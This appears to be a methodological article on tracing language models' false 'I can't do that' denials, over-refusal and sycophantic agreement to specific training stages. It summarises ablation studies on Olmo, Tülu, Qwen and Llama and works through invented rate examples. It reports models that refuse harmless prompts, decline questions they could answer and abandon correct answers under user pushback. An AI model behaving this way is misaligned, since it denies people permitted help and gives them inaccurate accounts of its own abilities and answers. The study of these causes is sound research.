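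In all three Qwen comparisons, the base model did much better than the assistant. DeepSeekMath is the exception. Its score fell by at least 80 points after SFT, then rose by at least 80 points after RLHF, ending slightly above the base model's score. Comparing only the base and final versions would have missed both changes.

The study also included sums with one correct option, which work like feasible twins of the sums with none. All four base models answered every one of these correctly, so they weren't objecting to everything. The later Qwen versions scored between 89% and 95% on them, and the instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath scored 86%. These later models could therefore do most of the sums, but they usually chose an option even when neither was right.

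Góral and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful can lead them to follow instructions at the expense of judgement. The increase in Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement after DPO fits that suggestion. However, some of the base models' apparent judgement may be a failure to follow instructions, because a base model that ignores "respond solely with A or B" and writes the answer to the sum also gets full marks.

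For Qwen2.5 14B, the difference nearly disappeared when the prompt mentioned that the answer might not be among the options. The base version then succeeded 91% of the time and the assistant 88%. The assistant could evidently recognise that the options were wrong, but it often needed a hint to say so. On a broader set of exam questions, the 14B base version no longer had an advantage, while the base versions of Qwen2-Math 7B and Qwen2.5 7B still did.

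This result is a reason not to assume that each training stage adds more false claims of "I can't". A stage that makes a model more willing to comply might reduce its false denials along with its justified objections. Góral and colleagues didn't test whether false denials fall, because even their feasible questions only asked the model to pick an option.

The last table lists the direction of each change, with the behaviour that the researchers actually measured.

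| Study | Behaviour measured | Versions compared | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Safety average that mixes refusing harmful prompts with answering harmless ones | SFT, DPO and RLVR | Down after DPO at all sizes; after RLVR, down at 8B and 70B and up at 405B |
| Zbib and colleagues | Over-refusal, in Llama and Qwen | Released assistant, added SFT, added DPO | Up after SFT; after DPO, up in Llama and down in Qwen |
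| Zbib and colleagues | Safety refusal, in Llama and Qwen | Released assistant, added SFT, added DPO | Up after SFT; after DPO, up in Llama and down in Qwen |
| Suresh and colleagues | Declining questions that an image can't settle | Unmodified model against SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO | Up sharply with SFT and ORPO, unevenly with DPO and little with SimPO |
| Suresh and colleagues | Refusing to describe an image | Unmodified model against SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO | No refusals before or after training |
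| Góral and colleagues | Noticing that no listed answer is correct, on simple sums | Base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions | Down from base to assistant in Qwen; down, then up in DeepSeekMath |

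## What a difference between two checkpoints can and cannot prove

Suppose a tester runs every checkpoint of one pipeline on the same tasks in the same format. The rate of false "I can't do that" answers is 2% for the base model, 11% for the SFT model, 8% for the DPO model and 7% for the final model. The stage differences are +9, −3 and −1 points, for a total of +5. These differences alone don't prove that SFT caused nine points of false denial or that DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) then removed four.

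But the differences would add up to the total change whatever caused them, because every rate between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. If the tester had mistakenly loaded an unrelated model instead of the DPO model, and it had said it couldn't do 30% of the tasks, the differences would have been +9, +19 and −23, which still add up to +5.

The −3 does show that the released DPO model says "I can't do that" on fewer tasks than the released SFT model. To find out what DPO contributed to the finished assistant, the tester would have to compare that assistant with one trained without DPO, which developers rarely release.

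### Leaving out one stage

A researcher can make the missing assistant with a branch run, a new training run that starts from a released checkpoint and leaves out or changes something. In this invented example, all four models share one SFT stage.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 11% | 6% |
| With DPO | 8% | 7% |

RL alone lowers the rate of false "I can't do that" answers from 11% to 6%, while DPO followed by RL lowers it only to 7%. The finished assistant would therefore have had a lower rate if the developer had left DPO out. Comparing the checkpoints in training order makes DPO look like the more useful stage, because the rate falls 3 points after DPO (from 11% to 8%) and only 1 point after RL (from 8% to 7%).

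One way to give each stage a single number is to average its effect over both orders of adding the stages. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. DPO changes the rate by −3 when added first and +1 when added second, which averages to −1. RL changes it by −5 when added first and −1 when added second, which averages to −3. The averages still add up to −4, but RL now gets most of the credit.

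If the stages had acted independently, they would have removed 3 + 5 = 8 points and left a rate of 3%. The gap between that and the actual 7% is the interaction:

*d*(both) − *d*(DPO only) − *d*(RL only) + *d*(neither) = 7 − 8 − 6 + 11 = 4 points

Overlap could explain part of the gap. If RL would have removed every denial that DPO removes, the model with both stages would deny 6% of the tasks. The remaining percentage point needs another cause. One possibility is that DPO turned occasional denials on a few tasks into constant ones, since RL with a checking program gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all denials. An average hides this kind of effect, so a tester should publish all four rates.

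Ettinger and colleagues ran a real comparison of this kind on the 7B Olmo 3 Think model, but measured capabilities instead of denials.

| Test | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT and RLVR | SFT, DPO and RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |

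DPO adds 2.6 points to the average score without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so the two stages hardly interact on that measure. On GPQA, however, RLVR lowers the score by 3.1 points when it follows SFT directly and raises it by 1.6 when it follows DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, each stage alone slightly lowers the score, but both together raise it by 2.7 points.

These scores come from one run of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The two RLVR runs also used slightly different data, because Ai2 removed the problems that each starting model found too easy. That probably matters little, since the SFT model did about as well when trained on the problems chosen for the DPO model. Still, the GPQA result suggests that RL might increase or reduce false denials depending on whether DPO came first.

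### Separating the objective, the data and the starting model

Even a branch run that leaves out DPO entirely doesn't show which part of DPO mattered. The name of a stage covers a training objective, a dataset and the model that the stage starts from. To separate them, a researcher changes one and keeps the other two:

- To test the objective, train the same SFT model on the same preferred answers, but with the SFT loss.
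- To test the data, run DPO on the same SFT model with only some of the pairs, or with new answers to the same prompts.
- To test the starting model, run DPO with the same pairs on a different SFT model.

Blank and colleagues did all three in their study of sycophantic agreement, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Their design is the best one available to copy in a study of false denials.

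| Starting model | Further training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT | None | 12.5% |
| | Ai2's DPO | 31.6% |
| | Ai2's DPO, then RL | 33.0% |
| | DPO on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B only | 38.1% |
| | DPO on the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged only | 21.1% |
| | SFT on the preferred answers | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | None | 11.4% |
| | Ai2's DPO | 7.0% |
| | DPO on Olmo 3's pairs | 28.6% |
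| | DPO on Tülu 3's prompts, with new answers from the two Qwen models | 27.0% |

The rise after Olmo 3's DPO persists through RL, and the branch runs locate its source within the preference data. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produces more sycophantic agreement than training on everything, while the judged pairs alone produce much less. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the run on the Qwen pairs, not 38.1%.)

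The Qwen pairs alone raise the rate by 25.6 points and the judged pairs alone raise it by 8.6, but together, with a small set of longer conversations, they raise it by only 19.1. The full dataset behaves more like a blend of its parts than a sum, with the judged pairs diluting the effect of the Qwen pairs. Someone who tested only the judged pairs would have found a rise and might have blamed them, even though the full dataset would probably have raised the rate more without them.

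Starting from a different SFT model made little difference. Olmo 3's preference pairs raised the rate by 19.1 points when applied to Olmo 3's SFT model and by 17.2 points when applied to Tülu 3's. Tülu 3's own DPO stage lowered the rate. Keeping Tülu 3's prompts and replacing only the answers also produced a large rise. The rise therefore comes mainly from the answers, though Blank and colleagues used Olmo 3's DPO settings throughout, which may also differ from those used for the official Tülu 3 model.

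The objective also matters, since SFT on the preferred answers had less effect than DPO even at five times the learning rate. Six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones ended between 32% and 45%. Two of those results are less reliable because more than a quarter of the replies to objections contained no readable answer.

The result also depends on which objections the user makes. The figures above come from objections like "Are you sure?" When the user named a particular wrong answer, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. A tester who used only those objections would have concluded that DPO had no effect. A tester could also miss an effect on false denials if the SFT model already denied nearly every item in the test.

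Other groups could run similar experiments on denials. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model trained on, retrained Olmo 3 7B with SFT, DPO and RL, using Ai2's released checkpoints and data. The DPO run used eight GPUs. SFT started from the base model, whereas Ai2's Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model, so the *WildTrace* SFT model is a kind of branch. Comparing the two models' denials would help show what the extra Think SFT stage contributed.

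Before subtracting one model's rate of false "I can't do that" answers from another's, a researcher should confirm that the second model was trained from the first. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Ai2's logged SFT run for OLMo 2 1B started from a checkpoint that isn't public. The released base and SFT models may therefore not be an exact before-and-after pair.

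Repeating a stage unaltered before changing anything also helps, because a fault in the set-up could be mistaken for an effect of the change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reran OLMo 2 1B's SFT and DPO stages and got refusal rates within 3 points of Ai2's on six of seven prompt sets.

### Matched SFT models that respond differently to DPO

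Blank and colleagues' two SFT models responded similarly to the same pairs, but other models may respond differently, even if they behave alike beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, which had already been trained on about 49 billion tokens, on another 500 million tokens each. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about safety, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through identical SFT and DPO.

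After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. Their instruction-following and capability scores were also within about a point of each other. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text model but only 24.0 in the safety-text model. These are averages over three training runs, and the 8.2-point difference between the two drops had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

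RL had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues trained both SFT models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to refusals. The web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. Both reached about 59% accuracy, so the difference evidently didn't come from one model learning the task better.

This experiment measured safety refusals, not false denials. But the safety-text model also kept more of its refusals of harmless and borderline requests, so the effect wasn't limited to requests a model should refuse. If false denials behave the same way, two SFT models could both deny 11% of feasible tasks, yet the same DPO training could lower that rate by 3 points in one and 8 points in the other. The difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would then depend on the particular SFT model, and testing the SFT models' answers might not have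 predicted it.

The timing of the safety text mattered too. DPO lowered refusal by an average of about 36 points across the three test sets when Lu and colleagues gave a model the safety text and then web text, but by only about 21 when they reversed the order.

The effect shrank as the extra text became a smaller share of training. The protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of the model's earlier training data. It was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between runs, and about half a point at 0.0125%. Olmo 3's midtraining, at 100 billion tokens, equals about 1.7% of its earlier pretraining, so the whole stage might affect how DPO changes the model. The Tülu 3 conversations within it equal only about 0.02%, close to the share at which Lu and colleagues found almost no protection. But their experiments used 1B models and one kind of text at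 a time, so the comparison is only rough.

### Reversing the order of two stages

In the invented example of DPO and RL, the effect of adding DPO second was calculated by comparing the RL-only model with the model that had both. No model was actually trained with RL first and then DPO, and such a model might have had a different rate.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) put finished assistants through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and tested both orders. One round taught the models to decline questions they couldn't answer, and the other taught them to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. The table shows how often each version refused the harmless prompts in XSTest.

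| Tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Both datasets mixed together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Reversing the order of knowledge tuning and safety tuning changed over-refusal by 48 to 60 points. In Llama, knowledge tuning raised the rate by 33 points when it came first and by 62 when it came second. In Llama and Qwen, the second round of tuning largely determined the over-refusal rate. In Gemma, knowledge tuning followed by safety tuning produced far less over-refusal than either alone, which you couldn't have predicted from the separate runs. The paper gives only one result for each version, but reversing the order moved the rate in the same direction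 in all three models.

The order also affected a behaviour closer to false denial. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Llama version with safety tuning first declined 81.5% of the questions, compared with 41.4% for the other order. The original Llama had answered 26.5% correctly, and the safety-first version attempted only about 18.5%, so it must have declined some questions that the original could answer, amounting to at least 8% of the whole set. Those refusals would be false denials if the tuned model still knew the answers and claimed that it didn't, which Son and colleagues didn't test.

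### Variation between training runs

A released checkpoint is the result of one training run. If the developer repeated the run with the same data in a different random order, the weights would differ, and so might the denial rate. Zbib and colleagues' two DPO runs on Llama, described earlier, used the same pairs but ended 45 points apart in over-refusal. Most repeats are probably much closer than that, but you can't tell how close from one run.

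The paired test on shared tasks is enough to support the claim that Ai2's released DPO model answers "I can't do that" on fewer tasks than its released SFT model, because that claim is about two fixed sets of weights. The claim that this DPO recipe reduces such denials also covers training runs that nobody has done, so supporting it requires repeated training runs.

Suppose a researcher repeats DPO three times from an SFT model that denies 11% of tasks, and gets rates of 6.1%, 8.0% and 9.9%. The average fall is 3 points and the standard deviation between runs is 1.9. With three runs, the 95% interval for the fall is

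3 ± 4.30 × 1.9 / √3 = 3 ± 4.7

or from a rise of 1.7 points to a fall of 7.7. Every run reduced denials, yet the researcher can't rule out that the recipe has no effect on average. With ten runs and the same spread, the interval would be 1.6 to 4.4 points.

Interactions are harder to establish because they combine several rates. Suppose the SFT model is fixed, and the DPO-only, RL-only and combined models each vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The interaction then has a standard deviation of 1.9 × √3, or about 3.3 points. If the researcher trained each model only once, the 4-point interaction in the invented example could easily be due to chance.

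Lu and colleagues' use of three runs is therefore a strength. Blank and colleagues report intervals of about one point or less for most of their rates, but these measure uncertainty from the choice of questions, not differences between training runs. Their case relies more on finding the same pattern across many pairs of answer-writing models and two starting models.

### What each claim needs

Claims about the source of false denials need more evidence as they become more specific. This table starts with the easiest to support.

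| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The rate first rises after SFT | The same tasks and prompt format for the base and SFT models, few unreadable answers and a paired test |
| This SFT recipe raises the rate | The same comparison over several training runs |
| The SFT data raises it, whatever the objective and starting model contribute | Runs that change only the data, each repeated |
| The SFT data is why the finished assistant denies tasks | The same runs continued through DPO and RL |
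| These examples caused it | Retraining without them, compared with removing the same number of similar examples at random |

The first claim does not extend to the finished assistant. DPO might have removed all the denials that SFT introduced and added others, so changing the SFT data might not help users. To find out, a researcher has to run the later training stages on the altered SFT model. Those stages may also need new data, because part of Tülu 3's preference data consists of answers from the original SFT model.

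The last claim needs a comparison with randomly removed examples because removing any examples changes the training run. Suppose an SFT model falsely answers "I can't do that" on 11% of feasible tasks, and retraining it without 475 suspect examples lowers the rate to about 5% in each of several runs. If removing 475 other, randomly chosen examples leaves the rate between 10% and 12%, the suspect examples probably caused much of the problem. Adding them to a dataset that has no similar examples would test whether they can cause false answers on their own.

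Training examples may contribute to a behaviour even if removing them doesn't change it, because the remaining examples may teach the same behaviour. Blank and colleagues tried a method that scores each preference pair by how closely it matches the change in the model's internal activity. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs made no difference to sycophantic agreement.

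Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs helped explain why. With 10,000 pairs, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 14.3%, barely above the SFT model's 12.5%. It reached 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, almost the rate after Ai2's full DPO. The cause was spread across so many pairs that no small set was responsible. False denials may be easier to trace, but a similar result is possible.

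### From open models to closed ones

Results from open models show what a type of training can do, but they are weak evidence about which stage caused a closed model's denials. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 come from the same institute and have versions of similar size, yet DPO more than doubled sycophantic agreement in one and reduced it in the other. Predicting Tülu 3's result from Olmo 3's would have been wrong, and closed models' training pipelines probably differ from both much more than the two differ from each other.

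Model size adds uncertainty because results at one size may not hold at another. Most of the branch runs described here used models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, and even Olmo 3's largest version has only 32 billion. Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement rose from 0.6% in Qwen3-0.6B to 13.6% in Qwen3-32B, but fell from 46.4% in OLMo 2 7B to 27.1% in OLMo 2 32B. A score can also rise after a training stage at one size and fall at another, as Tülu 3's safety average did after RLVR.

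An explanation of how a stage produces a behaviour should apply to other models more reliably than the finding that a particular stage produced it. If further experiments showed that a model learns false denials from preference pairs when the model that wrote the preferred answers makes them more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones, any developer using such pairs would have a reason to test both answer-writing models, but would still need to confirm the effect at its own scale and with its own data.

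Outsiders can't trace a false "I can't do that" to a training stage in a closed model, because they lack its earlier checkpoints and training data. They can vary the prompt to find out when Claude or GPT says it can't do a task, and the pattern may resemble one that researchers have traced in Olmo 3. But several kinds of training could produce the same pattern, and filters or hidden instructions outside the model might contribute.
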